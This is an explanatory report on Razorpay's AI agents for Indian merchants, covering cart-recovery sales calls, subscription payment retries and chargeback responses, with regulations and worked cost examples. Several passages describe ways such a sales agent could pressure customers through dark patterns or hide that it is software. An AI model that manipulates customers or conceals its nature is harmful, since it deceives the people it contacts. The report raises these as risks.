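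A telecom operator can now act against a suspected spammer after three complaints instead of five, if the operator's own AI system has flagged the same sender. An agent that calls 600 people would reach three complaints if one person in 200 complained. For a first violation, TRAI's 2025 rules bar outgoing service on all of the sender's lines for 15 days, so a careless sales campaign could also stop a shop from phoning customers about deliveries. Later violations bring disconnection for a year and blacklisting. *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (Mehta, 2026) reported 1.529 million complaints, action against more than 124,000 telecom resources and the blacklisting of 374 entities.

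TRAI lists a further amendment to the regulations, dated 4 November 2026, so merchants should rely on the current text rather than the September news reports.

Approved templates limit what the language model can write. Under the July terms, Razorpay requires merchants to register on the platform that TRAI prescribes for commercial senders and to use only approved templates and content. In a text message, the agent can fill in a name, a product and a link, but it can't write a new message for each customer. On WhatsApp, a business needs the customer's opt-in and must open the conversation with a template that WhatsApp has approved, but it can write freely for 24 hours after the customer's latest message. The agent therefore has the most freedom in what it says once a customer has replied or answered the phone.

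That freedom brings in consumer law. India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines in 2023 against "dark patterns", which are designs or tactics that mislead or pressure people into choices they might not otherwise make. KPMG lists 13 of them. Several could easily occur in a sales call:

- False urgency: the agent claims that two pairs of headphones are left when the stock record shows 40.
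- Confirm shaming: it suggests that only a careless person would turn down such a saving.
- Bait and switch: it promises one offer and replaces it with another when the customer comes to pay.
- Nagging: it keeps contacting a customer who hasn't responded.

Razorpay prohibits its agents from using dark patterns, and its marketplace review screens for them. An agent may mention a deadline only if the merchant's offer really ends then. Razorpay also says that when a customer says no, the agent stops and doesn't return with a bigger discount. It gives no maximum number of attempts for a customer who doesn't answer, though repeated attempts to reach these customers are the more likely way for an agent to become a nuisance.

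### Who answers for consent and disclosure?

Razorpay promises in its explainer that no agent contacts a customer "without a valid consent signal". The July terms make the merchant responsible for consent. Wherever an agent sends communications for a merchant, clause 3.11 requires the merchant to hold valid consents, honour opt-outs and follow telecom and WhatsApp rules. The clause describes Razorpay as providing only "the technical means" of delivery.

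The two positions are compatible if Razorpay checks whether consent is recorded and the merchant is responsible for whether it is valid. Razorpay says it checks consent for voice calls against the merchant's own customer records. If a merchant ticked the consent box for everyone who had asked only for delivery updates, Razorpay's check would pass, but the merchant's sales calls to those customers would still be unlawful.

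This check has a weakness under the September amendment. According to Business Standard, consents that a business already held now count only if it obtained them verifiably and then registers them on the telecom operators' digital platform. A check against the merchant's records alone would accept an old consent that was never registered. Razorpay's explainer predates the amendment, so merchants may want to ask whether the company has since updated the check.

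Razorpay promises more on opt-outs than TRAI requires. TRAI lets a business ask for consent again 90 days after a customer opts out, but Razorpay says it suppresses these customers permanently. It can do so only if the refusal reaches its system. The agent can record a refusal made on a call, but someone at the shop has to enter one sent to the shop by email. Razorpay doesn't say whether a refusal on the phone also stops WhatsApp messages.

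The terms are weaker on telling customers that they are talking to an AI. The merchant alone is responsible for this disclosure, and only where the law or the merchant's own privacy commitments require it. The declaration under TRAI's September rules goes to the telecom operator, not the person who answers the phone. In Razorpay's sample greeting, the agent speaks as "I" and doesn't mention that it is software. A merchant could use a similar greeting without breaching the disclosure clause, unless another law or its own privacy notice required more. An agent that claimed to be human when asked would breach the terms' ban on false or misleading information.

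The promises in the explainer are compatible with the merchant's duties. Razorpay's check may spare some customers an unwanted call, but it doesn't give the merchant a defence if the consent turns out to be invalid, because the explainer isn't part of the contract.

### What experiments have found

Merchants have a commercial reason not to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%.

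Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the conversation and when customers had used AI before. The experiment predates today's language models, and many more people have now used AI, so the effect may be smaller now. Merchants still have a reason to measure sales with the disclosure switched on, because a trial without it could greatly overstate what a merchant that discloses will earn.

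The timing of a reminder also affects whether customers buy. In *The Double-Edged Effects of E-Commerce Cart Retargeting* (2021), Li, Luo, Lu and colleagues ran two field experiments with more than 40,500 customers who had abandoned carts. They randomly assigned customers to get a reminder by email or app at different times after leaving, or to get none. Customers who got a reminder within 30 minutes to an hour were less likely to buy than those who got none, but reminders sent one to three days later increased purchases. A further experiment with 23,900 customers found the same pattern for text messages.

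These results are a good reason not to have the agent call everyone as soon as they leave, and a delay of one to three days fits within TRAI's seven-day limit. However, the reminders were not conversations, and a quick call may still help someone whose card has just failed.

### Counting the sales the agent added

Razorpay's launch documents give no recovery rate for the cart agent. Even a high rate would be weak evidence of profit, because some customers leave to find a card, compare prices or wait for payday, then come back and buy without any help. If the agent contacts them before they return, a simple count of its recovered purchases will include theirs.

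An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Customers abandon 1,000 carts worth ₹1,500 each. The merchant can contact 600 of these customers, at ₹5 per contact, and offers each 10% off. Of the 600, 48 buy, but 18 would have bought anyway at full price. The merchant's margin per sale is ₹450 (30%) before the discount and ₹300 after it.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sales credited to the agent | 48 × ₹1,350 | ₹64,800 |
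| Margin on the 30 additional sales | 30 × ₹300 | ₹9,000 |
| Discounts for the 18 who would have paid full price | 18 × ₹150 | −₹2,700 |
| Cost of contact | 600 × ₹5 | −₹3,000 |
| **Net gain** | | **₹3,300** |

The merchant sees ₹64,800 in recovered sales but is only ₹3,300 better off before paying for the agent. Razorpay lets agent providers charge by outcome. If a provider charged a hypothetical 5% of recovered sales, its fee would be ₹3,240, leaving the merchant ₹60 better off.

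The discount accounts for much of the gap. A reminder without a coupon would need only 14 additional sales to produce the same ₹3,300, because each would earn the full ₹450. Fewer people would probably respond, but the merchant could lose more than half of the 30 additional buyers and still make as much.

In practice, nobody can tell which 18 of the 48 buyers would have returned without being contacted. The merchant can estimate their number with a control group of randomly chosen customers whom the agent could contact but doesn't. If 600 contacted customers produce 48 sales and 600 uncontacted ones produce 18, the merchant earns ₹14,400 in margin from the contacted group, less ₹3,000 in contact costs, or ₹11,400. It earns ₹8,100 from the other group, which pays full price. The difference is again ₹3,300.

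The comparison must include everyone assigned to each group. People who answered the phone may have been keener to buy in the first place, so counting only them could overstate the agent's effect. The merchant should also assign customers rather than carts, so that nobody who leaves two carts ends up in both groups. It should keep counting purchases for several weeks, because some of the seemingly additional buyers may only have bought sooner than they otherwise would have.

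A small shop may have too few customers to tell whether there is a net gain. With 600 customers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the net gain runs from a loss of about ₹2,100 to a gain of about ₹8,700. At the same purchase rates, the merchant would need roughly 1,600 customers in each group before the interval excluded a loss. A shop that can contact 600 customers a month would need more than five months to reach the total of 3,200.

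## Recovering failed subscription payments

The subscription recovery agent handles failed payments from customers who have already agreed to pay. For example, a subscriber to a ₹499 monthly plan gave the merchant a mandate when she signed up, but this month's debit failed. The merchant can't collect the money until the cause of the failure is resolved. Sometimes that happens without her doing anything, such as when her salary arrives, but retries won't work if she has cancelled the mandate.

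### How a mandate works

The E-mandate Framework of April 2026 applies to recurring payments by card, UPI and prepaid wallet. The Reserve Bank of India requires the customer to register each mandate once and pass an additional security check, such as entering a UPI PIN. One check can cover both registration and the first payment if they happen at the same time. Every mandate has an end date and covers either a fixed or a variable amount. For variable payments, the bank must let the customer set a maximum.

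At least 24 hours before each debit, the bank must send the customer a notice with the merchant's name, the amount, the date and time, and the mandate's reference number. After another security check, the customer can refuse that payment or withdraw the whole mandate. If she does nothing, the debit can go ahead provided it is within the limit, which is usually ₹15,000 but is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

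The customer has to authenticate every payment above the limit. According to Stripe's *India off-session payments*, the notice to card customers includes a link for this, while UPI doesn't support debits above ₹15,000 when the customer isn't present. A merchant with an ₹18,000 annual plan may therefore lose a card renewal just because the customer ignored the notice.

### Why debits fail

Most debits fail on AutoPay, UPI's feature for recurring payments. NPCI's *Ecosystem Statistics* for September 2024 shows that State Bank of India, which had by far the most AutoPay debits, approved 29.38% of about 109 million. The bank declined 69.62% for business reasons, a category that includes low balances and exceeded limits, and 1.00% for technical reasons such as an outage.

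AutoPay approval rates fell from about 50% in January 2024 to 30% in November 2025, while monthly transactions rose from 119 million to 1,272 million, according to NPCI data reported in The Mainstream's *UPI Autopay wins merchant trust on scale and cost*. Successful debits therefore rose from roughly 60 million a month to 380 million, which helps explain why merchants tolerate the failures. Industry executives blamed low balances, expired mandates and limits set by individual banks. One of them, the head of the savings app Jar, put the success rate for cards at around 70%.

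These figures probably overstate how many subscribers fail to pay. NPCI counts transactions, so a merchant that tries an empty account four times may add four failures. The problem is still large enough that *UPI AutoPay's endless woes forcing an industry rethink* (SH, 2025) described businesses returning to cards. But The Mainstream's figures show the card share of recurring payments falling from 42% to about 25% by late 2025, which doesn't support a general return.

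Merchants can recover some of these payments by waiting, but others need the customer.

| Cause | Can a retry alone work? | What the customer may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low balance | Yes, if money arrives before the last retry | Add money |
| Bank or network fault | Usually, once the fault is over | Nothing |
| Bank couldn't deliver the notice | Often, with a later attempt | Change payment method if it happens again |
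| Expired card | Only if the bank has moved the mandate to the replacement card | Otherwise, enter a new card |
| Blocked card | Only if the bank unblocks it | Use another card or payment method |
| Paused mandate | No | Resume it |
| Cancelled or expired mandate | No | Authenticate a new one |

The Reserve Bank allows banks to move existing mandates to reissued cards, so an expired card doesn't always end in a failed payment.

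Cancelled mandates cause confusion because a subscription is an arrangement with the merchant, while the mandate is a separate permission held at the bank. *Operationalising UPI Autopay Interoperability* (Guru, 2026) reported on two events that Razorpay held in June with an alliance of merchants, where many customers were said to believe that cancelling a subscription also cancels the mandate. This mistake leads to a large share of user disputes. In the opposite case, a customer cancels the mandate in her UPI app without telling the merchant. She may have meant to end the subscription, or only to remove a payment she no longer recognised.

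A merchant can sometimes learn that a customer has cancelled a mandate before the next debit. According to Juspay's *Troubleshooting FAQs*, when a customer pauses or revokes a UPI mandate, the merchant's payment provider is notified and tells the merchant. Stripe, however, warns that it may not detect a cancellation until it attempts the payment.

### Razorpay's sequence without an agent

Razorpay already retries failed subscription payments for merchants without an agent installed. According to Razorpay's *Payment Retries*, a subscription becomes "pending" after the first failure. Razorpay emails the customer a link for changing the card and, if the merchant has turned on alerts, notifies the merchant's server. The merchant can decide whether to keep providing the service in the meantime.

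When a subscription payment by UPI or card fails, Razorpay retries it on each of the next three days. A successful payment makes the subscription active again. If the third retry fails, the subscription becomes "halted". Razorpay last updated the page describing this schedule on 8 October 2026.

When a payment is debited from a bank account under what Razorpay calls an "Emandate", the bank may take more than 24 hours to confirm or reject it, and Razorpay waits for the answer before it retries. The documentation gives no maximum number of retries for this method. If a payment is due on a bank holiday, Razorpay charges the account a day early, or three days early if the previous day is a holiday too.

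The merchant has good reason to reach the customer before the subscription is halted. If the customer changes her card while the subscription is pending, Razorpay charges the latest invoice automatically. If she changes it after the halt, the subscription becomes active again, but the merchant has to charge the invoices from the halted period manually. Razorpay doesn't support manual charges on Indian cards, so the merchant has to send those customers a link and ask them to pay what they owe.

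The same restriction affects customers who are short of money for only a day. Suppose a cardholder adds ₹2,000 to her account an hour after the debit fails and tells the shop. The shop can't manually charge her Indian card again, but she can pay through the link in the email or wait for the next day's retry.

Customers can also use the link to change payment method. Card subscribers can switch to another card, UPI or a bank-account mandate, but UPI subscribers can switch only to a card. A customer who cancelled her UPI mandate by accident therefore can't set up a new one on that page, and the merchant would presumably have to start a new subscription for her. This is awkward in India, where, by The Mainstream's count, nearly 400 million people use UPI and only about 50 million have credit cards.

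### NPCI's limits on retries

Razorpay's three retries match NPCI's maximum for UPI AutoPay. *NPCI Guidelines On UPI And API Usage* (Khanduri, 2025) summarises a circular of 21 May 2025, which took effect that August and allows one attempt and up to three retries, all outside peak hours. According to Paytm's *UPI Rules Changing from August 1*, NPCI counts by sequence number, so the limit restarts with each billing cycle. The stockbroker Upstox quotes the circular as setting the limit "per mandate", which could instead suggest that a customer gets three retries over a whole subscription.

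Debits are permitted before 10 am, from 1 pm to 5 pm, and after 9.30 pm, a total of 16.5 hours a day. *Morning UPI Failures* (Jha, 2026) reported that NPCI began strict enforcement in May 2026. A debit scheduled for 10.30 am would now probably fail even if the customer had enough money.

A merchant must also confirm that the previous attempt failed before retrying, or it may debit the customer twice. Confirmation can take time when a bank is slow to respond. Under the 2025 circular, providers must wait 90 seconds before each status check and may make only three checks in two hours.

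### Does each retry need a new notice?

If every retry needs its own notice, the merchant has to wait at least 24 hours between attempts. Payment companies give different answers.

Adyen's *UPI Autopay for API only* describes one international provider's process for retrying debits. Each notice has a number, and the customer's bank accepts a debit only if it carries the number of a successful notice. If a debit fails, the merchant may retry up to three times with the same number, at least an hour apart, and needs a new notice only if all the retries fail. Juspay's older instructions allow two retries per notice.

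According to Guru, Razorpay told merchants at the June events that the notice must go out again before every retry. Razorpay was answering a question about a new version of AutoPay that NPCI was introducing, so the answer may not apply to every mandate in use today. The Reserve Bank's framework doesn't mention retries, but it requires 24 hours' notice of the actual debit, including its date and time. A notice for a debit on Monday doesn't give the time of a second attempt on Tuesday.

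Adyen gives detailed instructions for making several retries on one notice, so banks' systems seem to accept them. Razorpay reads the rule more strictly, which fits a schedule of one retry a day. A merchant on Razorpay should assume that each retry needs a new notice unless Razorpay confirms otherwise.

Besides adding delay, each notice gives the subscriber an easy way to stop the payments. According to Google's *Manage AutoPay*, customers can tap the notice and pause or cancel the mandate with their UPI PIN. A subscriber with an empty account could get four such notices for one ₹499 debit.

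### What is left for "smarter" retries

Razorpay promises "smarter retry logic" on its product page. The agent can choose the day and hour of each attempt if Razorpay's subscription system lets it depart from the standard schedule, but the company hasn't disclosed whether it does. The agent can't make the bank accept a fourth retry, debit an account at 6 pm or skip the notice.

Choosing which day to retry a failed payment could help a lot. Suppose a debit fails on 28 July and the subscriber's salary arrives on 1 August. Razorpay's ordinary retries fall on 29, 30 and 31 July, so they run out the day before she has the money. An agent could notice that her last three successful payments all came early in the month and save a retry for 1 August.

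The mandate may prevent this. Adyen lists three timing rules for monthly UPI mandates: the merchant may debit up to the billing day, only on the billing day, or from the billing day to the end of the cycle. Under all three, 1 August is too late for a payment due on 28 July. Mandates without a fixed frequency don't have this restriction. Razorpay doesn't specify in its retry documentation which rules its UPI subscriptions use. A merchant whose customers are often paid on the 1st could get much the same benefit without an agent by billing them on the 3rd.

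Choosing the hour probably helps less. An attempt at 11 pm may work better than one at 8 am if the customer's wages arrive in the evening. But if the account stays empty for a week, an attempt at any permitted hour in the next three days will fail.

Until recently, a retry also had to go through the same payment aggregator and gateway as the original mandate. If that gateway was down, the retry failed too. NPCI's new version of AutoPay is meant to let merchants or aggregators send a debit through whichever gateway is working best. Guru reports that Razorpay expected broad readiness by September 2026, though merchants doubted that smaller and regional banks would be ready so soon. Existing mandates have to migrate gradually.

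Better routing would give an agent another decision to make, but it wouldn't recover payments that fail because the customer has too little money. According to The Mainstream, technical declines make up around 0.5% of AutoPay transactions. NPCI's definition of a technical decline covers faults at banks and at NPCI itself, so it may miss some gateway failures. Unless gateway failures are very common, most of the recoverable money depends on the customer's balance.

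### What the agent does

Razorpay's agent analyses the failed payment, chooses when to retry and contacts the subscriber. In its explainer, Razorpay describes calls to "at-risk subscribers" in English or Hindi, using ElevenLabs for speech. Merchants don't need to set up the ElevenLabs connector or have their own contract with the company. The extra charges and consent rules for calls about abandoned purchases also apply to these calls.

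The agent first has to find out why a payment failed, which may be difficult. Guru writes that the current AutoPay system can't distinguish a low balance from technical downtime or handle them differently. But NPCI publishes separate totals for business and technical declines, so someone in the payment chain can tell them apart. Stripe receives specific codes for a cancelled mandate, an undelivered notice and a payment the customer didn't approve. Razorpay's agent can probably recognise a cancelled mandate reliably but has to guess more often about other failures.

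A good agent would use the reason a payment failed to decide whether to call the customer. After a bank outage, it should retry without contacting her. If her balance is low, it could tell her when the next attempt will come, so she can add money in time. If her card has expired, it could send a link to add a new one. If she has cancelled the mandate, it should ask whether she meant to, and accept her answer.

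A language model has an advantage over a fixed retry schedule because it can use what subscribers say about why they haven't paid. If a subscriber says she gets paid on Friday, the agent could record the date. If she has changed banks, it could record that she needs a new mandate, and if she cancelled because the app stopped working on her phone, it could record a complaint for the merchant.

The agent also has to be careful about how it tries to keep customers who want to cancel. Presenters at the June events noted the tension between making cancellation simple, as the Reserve Bank wants, and offering customers a reason to stay. Offering a cheaper plan once is ordinary selling, but making a customer listen to three offers before telling her how to cancel would be close to a "subscription trap", one of the dark patterns that Razorpay bans.

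### Evidence from calls and timed retries

The closest published results for the calls come from ElevenLabs' *Razorpay scales outbound merchant engagement with ElevenAgents*. Razorpay used ElevenLabs' voice agents to make more than 35,000 calls in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Close to 28% of the calls connected, which ElevenLabs says matches human call centres. One purpose of the calls was to win back customers who had stopped using Razorpay. Early results indicated better reactivation, but ElevenLabs gives no figure.

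These calls went to Razorpay's own merchants, who have a business reason to answer their payment company. A subscriber to a music app may ignore an unknown number. The 28% figure is evidence that the technology can handle calls on this scale in India, but it isn't a recovery rate for subscriptions. Even in the trial, about seven calls in ten reached nobody.

Stripe has published more about how it times retries. Its *Automate payment retries* describes an AI model that uses signals such as how many devices have recently presented the same card. The model also uses the time of day, because debit card payments in some countries succeed slightly more often at 12.01 am. New accounts start with up to eight retries over two weeks, and merchants can extend the period to two months.

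Stripe doesn't give a recovery rate on that page or compare the model with a fixed schedule, and it doesn't use these retries for cards issued in India. Stripe's approach is therefore weak evidence for Razorpay's agent, which has at most three UPI retries, compared with eight for Stripe's model.

Stripe's rules for bank debits are a closer comparison. Stripe allows two retries within 30 days for the European SEPA system, and only when the account lacked funds. That is fewer attempts than in India, but a month is long enough to include almost any subscriber's payday. Razorpay's ordinary schedule makes all its retries within three days. If the agent can spread them out, it might recover much more from people with low balances. If it can't, its "smarter" retries can change little more than the time of day.

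Razorpay hasn't published a recovery rate for the agent, with or without a comparison group. It also hasn't disclosed which signals the agent uses, how many times it calls someone who doesn't answer, or how results differ between UPI and cards. Merchants will have to measure these things themselves.

### An example with 1,000 failed debits

Suppose a merchant has 1,000 failed debits of ₹499 each, worth ₹499,000 in total. In this invented example, 700 customers had too little money, 80 had an expired or blocked card, 20 were affected by a bank outage and 200 had cancelled their mandates. The table compares Razorpay's ordinary sequence with two versions of an agent, one that improves only the timing and one that also makes calls.

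| Cause | Failed debits | Recovered by the ordinary sequence | With better timing | With better timing and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low balance | 700 | 210 | 231 | 255 |
| Expired or blocked card | 80 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Bank outage | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cancelled mandate | 200 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **246** | **267** | **306** |

The agent's dashboard might attribute all 306 payments, worth ₹152,694, to the agent. The ordinary sequence would have recovered 246 of them, so the agent added 60, worth ₹29,940. A merchant who pays by results should check whether the fee is based on all 306 payments or only the additional 60.

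Better timing produced only 21 of the 60. That split is a guess, and another merchant's could be quite different. But whatever the split, even a perfect retry schedule couldn't collect the ₹99,800 from the 200 cancelled mandates. The ordinary sequence would waste up to 600 retries on them over three days, during which someone could have asked the customers what happened.

If the agent calls everyone except the 20 customers affected by the outage, and 28% of the calls connect, it has about 274 conversations. At an assumed ₹10 each, these cost ₹2,740, leaving ₹27,200 before the agent's own fee. On these figures, even the roughly 56 conversations about cancelled mandates bring in more than they cost (₹4,491 against ₹560).

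A merchant still has reason to reconsider those calls. Many of the 200 left on purpose and may see a call as an attempt to overrule their decision. A few complaints can be enough for a telecom operator to act against a suspected spammer. A single message with a link would reach the people who cancelled by mistake and bother the others less.

The value of the 60 recovered payments also depends on whether those subscribers keep paying. If all 60 stay for three more months, the merchant collects another ₹89,820. But a subscriber whose account was empty on the 10th of this month may well find it empty again on the 10th of next month, and the agent will have to call her again. Changing the billing date for these customers would be worth more than a successful retry.

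## Answering payment disputes

Unlike a failed subscription debit, a chargeback takes back money the merchant has already received. Razorpay's Dispute Responder agent prepares the merchant's reply to the customer's bank. Most of this work is finding the right documents and sending them before a deadline, which suits an agent well. But the bank or the payment network decides the dispute, so the agent can influence the result only through the evidence it sends.

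### From complaint to final decision

Many disputes begin as ordinary complaints. Razorpay's *Dispute Resolution Guide* advises customers to wait 7 to 10 business days for physical goods and then contact the merchant. If the merchant doesn't respond within 3 to 5 business days, Razorpay offers to mediate. Customers can also go straight to their bank or, for a UPI payment, complain in the UPI app.

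The bank may begin with a retrieval request, in which it asks only for information about the payment. Telr, a payment company whose documentation Cashfree hosts, calls this a "soft" chargeback. A good answer can end the matter, for example if the customer didn't recognise the shop's legal name on her statement.

If the customer's bank thinks the claim has merit, it raises a chargeback and provisionally credits the customer. According to Razorpay's *What is a Chargeback?*, the merchant sends its evidence to Razorpay, which checks it and forwards it to the acquiring bank (the bank that handles payments on the merchant's side). The acquiring bank then sends it through the network to the customer's bank. Even if the merchant wins at this stage, the other side can challenge the result twice more.

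| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time to respond at Razorpay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval request | The customer's bank asks about the payment | Nobody yet | Not listed |
| Chargeback | The bank demands the money back | The customer's bank | 3 business days |
| Pre-arbitration | The bank or customer challenges the merchant's defence | The customer's bank or the card network | 2 business days |
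| Arbitration | The two sides put their case to the network | The card network, or NPCI for UPI | 1 business day |

The customer's bank both brings the claim and judges the merchant's first reply. If the bank rejects that reply, the next step depends on the card network. According to Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration*, Visa issues an automated decision, and the merchant can respond only under certain conditions. Mastercard lets the two sides continue to pre-arbitration and makes the final ruling if neither concedes.

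### When the money goes, and what silence costs

Razorpay says it deducts the disputed amount and any associated fees from the merchant's account as soon as a dispute starts. Merchants who win get the money back, but this can take up to 30 days after they submit their evidence.

Razorpay's documentation is inconsistent about when the disputed amount is deducted. Its *About Disputes* puts the deduction only after the merchant loses. The timing may depend on the merchant's arrangement, so it is safer to plan for the earlier deduction. Timing also varies among other companies in India. According to Zoho's *Understanding the Dispute Process*, Zoho takes the money at the start of a card dispute but only after the merchant loses a UPI dispute. Adyen's *India domestic chargebacks with BillDesk* describes no deduction at the first notice for either type of payment.

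Missing the deadline costs the merchant the whole disputed amount. Curlec, Razorpay's Malaysian brand, explains in *Chargeback Fees & Penalties* that a merchant who responds late loses automatically, "regardless of the merits". Razorpay also warns that banks may hold back money from a business with many chargebacks.

Razorpay's deadline of three business days is short. Adyen lists 18 days to answer a Visa chargeback outside the United States and Canada, and 40 days for Mastercard. Zoho gives merchants 14 days. The deadlines probably differ partly because intermediaries reserve time to check and forward the evidence. Customers usually have 120 days to dispute a card payment, and up to 540 in some cases, such as travel bookings. A merchant could have three business days to find the delivery record for a parcel it sent four months ago, so the agent's speed may matter more at Razorpay than elsewhere.

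### How UPI disputes differ

Visa and Mastercard set the rules for disputes over their cards, while NPCI sets them for UPI and runs the system banks use to exchange claims. Juspay's *Dispute Management* lists the time merchants have to respond as 13 days for a UPI chargeback, five days each for pre-arbitration and arbitration, and 33 days for a fraud chargeback. If the merchant doesn't respond in time, NPCI's system automatically accepts the dispute, and the merchant loses the amount from its daily settlement and may also have to pay a penalty.

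NPCI limits how often customers can use this process. NPCI's *Addendum to OC-184 Modification in UPI chargeback rules and procedures* (2025) refers to caps of ten chargebacks per account and five between the same payer and payee, and exempts fraud claims from both. Since 15 July 2025, a customer's bank has been able to re-raise a chargeback blocked by these caps if it finds the complaint genuine. Under the circular, which TaxGuru reprints, the money moves between the banks at once and the merchant's bank has 15 calendar days to reply. If it misses that deadline, it is treated as having accepted the chargeback. If ordinary chargebacks have the same deadline, Juspay's 13 days would leave the bank two days to pass on the merchant's answer.

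Some UPI disputes are about whether the payment itself worked. Reason code 1065 covers payments that left the customer's account but failed on the merchant's side. Under NPCI's *Harmonisation of Turn Around Time(TAT) and customer compensation for failed transaction*, the merchant's bank must accept such a chargeback within four days, or NPCI debits the bank for the amount plus compensation. Under NPCI's *Auto acceptance & rejection of chargeback basis the TCC & Returns* (2025), NPCI's system can settle some chargebacks automatically, using the merchant's bank's confirmation that it credited the money or its record of returning it.

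NPCI has also changed how UPI disputes are arbitrated. According to Simpliance's *Circular regarding addendum to implementation of NRP and PRD process* (2025), the new procedure was due to start on 20 August 2025. It involves a review panel (NRP) and a dispute panel (PRD), each with its own fee. NPCI already used these panels for its cash-machine network, where it found that about 56% of arbitrations favoured the bank defending the claim. NPCI's *Implementation of revised fee structure of NRP & PRD process* (2025) attributes this to customers' banks escalating cases without enough checking. Results for UPI purchases may differ, but the figure shows that a merchant's case isn't necessarily weak because a bank escalates it.

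### What the agent does with a dispute

The agent can start from the reason code, which identifies what the customer's bank is alleging. It then collects the payment record from Razorpay, the order from Shopify and the courier's record from Shiprocket. It uses these to estimate the chance of winning and draft a response, which it submits or, in review-first mode, holds for the merchant.

Razorpay hasn't explained how the agent estimates that chance. For the estimate to be useful, merchants should win about 60 of every 100 disputes that the agent scores at 60%. A language model can produce a percentage without any record of such accuracy. Razorpay handles disputes for many merchants and could check the scores against past outcomes, but it hasn't said that it does. A merchant can make the same comparison once it has a few dozen results.

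According to *Disputes*, Razorpay's documentation for developers, a merchant responds to a dispute by writing an explanation of up to 1,000 characters and attaching at least one document, such as proof of shipping or a message from the customer. The merchant can also contest only part of the amount. If a ₹4,000 order contained two items and the courier lost the one that cost ₹1,500, the merchant could concede that amount and defend the other ₹2,500.

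A response saved as a draft isn't sent automatically at the deadline. If the agent uses the same system, an owner who overlooks its WhatsApp message for three business days could lose a dispute even though the evidence was ready. According to Stripe's *Set up and configure Smart Disputes*, the company's AI dispute service submits an AI-built response by default if one is available and the merchant has added no evidence. Razorpay may have given its agent a similar fallback, but it hasn't described one.

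Razorpay treats accepting a dispute as irreversible, so an agent that wrongly concedes a good case costs the merchant the full disputed amount. Merchants should require approval before the agent accepts a dispute, even if they let it submit defences on its own.

### Matching the evidence to the complaint

Proof of delivery helps a merchant when a customer says nothing arrived, but not when she says she never got her refund. Razorpay's *Submit Evidence* lists suggested documents for each reason code, and the table gives the main ones for common complaints.

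| Complaint | Code | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goods or services not received | UPI 1064 | Proof of delivery; the customer's messages about the order; refund and delivery terms |
| Not as described | UPI 1062 | Product description and pictures; proof of delivery; messages; return policy |
| Refund not received | UPI 1061 | Proof of the refund; a bank statement showing the same amount; messages confirming it |
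| Charged twice | UPI 1084 | Logs showing one transaction per authorisation; invoices for separate purchases |
| Fraudulent payment | UPI 128 | Logs showing authorisation; itemised invoice; delivery proof with the customer's name and address |
| Charged after cancelling a subscription | Mastercard 4841 | Cancellation policy; absence of a cancellation request; records of later use |

Some foreign card payments lack 3D Secure, an extra check such as a one-time password. Razorpay warns that the merchant's side has "very limited rights" to defend itself if the cardholder reports one of these payments as fraud. Even a signed delivery slip may prove only that a thief received the parcel. The agent should therefore give the merchant a low chance of winning such a dispute, even if the documents look complete.

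### A mixer that didn't arrive

Suppose a customer pays ₹4,000 by UPI for a kitchen mixer and later tells her bank that the mixer never came. Razorpay notifies the merchant of the dispute on Monday 16 November, with code 1064, so the merchant has until Thursday to respond.

The agent finds the payment and matches it to an order with the customer's address. The courier's record shows delivery to that address on 3 November, with a signature and a location scan. The agent also finds a message from 4 November in which the customer asked the shop whether the mixer's jar could go in a dishwasher. It attaches the delivery record, the message and the shop's delivery terms, then explains in two or three sentences how they fit together. The message is especially useful because it suggests that the customer had the mixer, which a courier's scan can't prove.

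If the courier's record still shows the parcel in transit on Thursday, a tracking number would prove only that the merchant sent it. In *Analyzing the evidence that helps businesses win “product not received” disputes*, Strubel and Chandy examined one million disputes that Stripe handled over 16 weeks. Merchants who submitted evidence after confirmed delivery had a win rate 27 percentage points higher than those with no delivery confirmation. For parcels still in transit, the difference was only two points.

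Strubel and Chandy therefore suggest waiting for delivery if the deadline allows, since most businesses on Stripe have at least 20 days to respond. A merchant with three business days usually can't wait. Its best remaining defence is to show that the delivery date the customer agreed to hasn't passed. If it has passed, or if the courier has lost the parcel, the customer is right and the merchant should accept the chargeback.

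### When a dispute is worth contesting

A merchant gains on average from contesting a dispute when

p × A > c

where p is the chance of winning, A is the amount and c is the cost of responding. Razorpay writes that fighting a chargeback "shouldn't take 3 hours", which implies that it sometimes does. At ₹300 an hour, those three hours cost ₹900. For the ₹4,000 mixer, the merchant needs a chance of winning above 900 ÷ 4,000, or 22.5%. If an agent did the same work for an invented fee of ₹100, the merchant would need only 2.5%.

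The saving matters most for small disputes. PhonePe, an Indian payments company, estimates that merchants win about a third of disputes on average. At that rate, spending three hours of staff time on a dispute would pay off only if the disputed amount were above ₹2,700, while using the ₹100 agent would pay off above ₹300. A shop that sells headphones for ₹1,500 and now ignores every dispute about them could reasonably start contesting those disputes.

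Escalation can change the result completely. Razorpay lists the following network fees.

| Network | Pre-arbitration | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | $0.75 | $600 |
| Mastercard | $15 | $675 |
| RuPay | None listed | ₹3,000 |
| UPI | None listed | ₹500 (NRP) and ₹3,000 (PRD), plus tax |

According to Razorpay's main chargeback page, the merchant pays the arbitration fee if the customer wins. In its Malaysian documentation, escalation fees apply whatever the outcome. Elsewhere, Razorpay mentions dispute fees of ₹200–600 per chargeback, although its network fee table lists none at that stage. If the merchant has to pay such a fee whether or not it contests the chargeback, the fee doesn't affect the decision to contest.

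To include arbitration, let q be the chance that the case goes to arbitration and the merchant loses there, and let F be the fee. The merchant should then contest when

p × A > c + q × F

Suppose q is 5%. The two UPI fees come to ₹4,130 with 18% tax, and Visa's fee is ₹54,000 at an assumed ₹90 to the dollar. For the ₹4,000 mixer, the merchant would need these chances of winning:

| Case | Staff (₹900) | Agent (₹100) |
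|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| UPI, 5% risk of losing at arbitration | 27.7% | 7.7% |
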